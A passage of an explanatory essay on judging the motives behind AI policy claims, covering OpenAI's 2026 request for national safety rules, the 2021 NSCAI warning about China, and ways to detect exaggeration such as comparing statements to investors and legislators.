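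The company's later requests are harder to interpret. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that a new stage in AI capabilities called for new policy, and asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules (Lehane, 2026). Such rules would restrict OpenAI, so a wish to avoid regulation can't explain the request. But they would also restrict its competitors, and a large company can usually comply more easily than a small one. The request could come from concern about safety, commercial calculation or both.

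Officials have similar incentives. In March 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade if current trends continued. It also recommended raising federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. The warning helped justify the spending, but the commissioners may well have believed it.

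By late 2026, China had not overtaken the United States, but more than four years of the decade remained. Trends had also changed, partly because the United States began restricting China's access to chips in 2022. A warning can lead people to prevent the outcome it describes, so the commission's forecast could turn out to be false even if it was reasonable at the time.

Comparing what an organisation tells different audiences can reveal signs of deliberate exaggeration. If a company tells investors that its lead is secure and tells legislators in the same month that China is about to overtake it, at least one statement is probably misleading. Spending is another clue, since a company that expects to release a far better model within a year should already be reserving the chips to run it. Statements in securities filings deserve more trust than those in interviews, because a company can face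 legal penalties for misleading investors.
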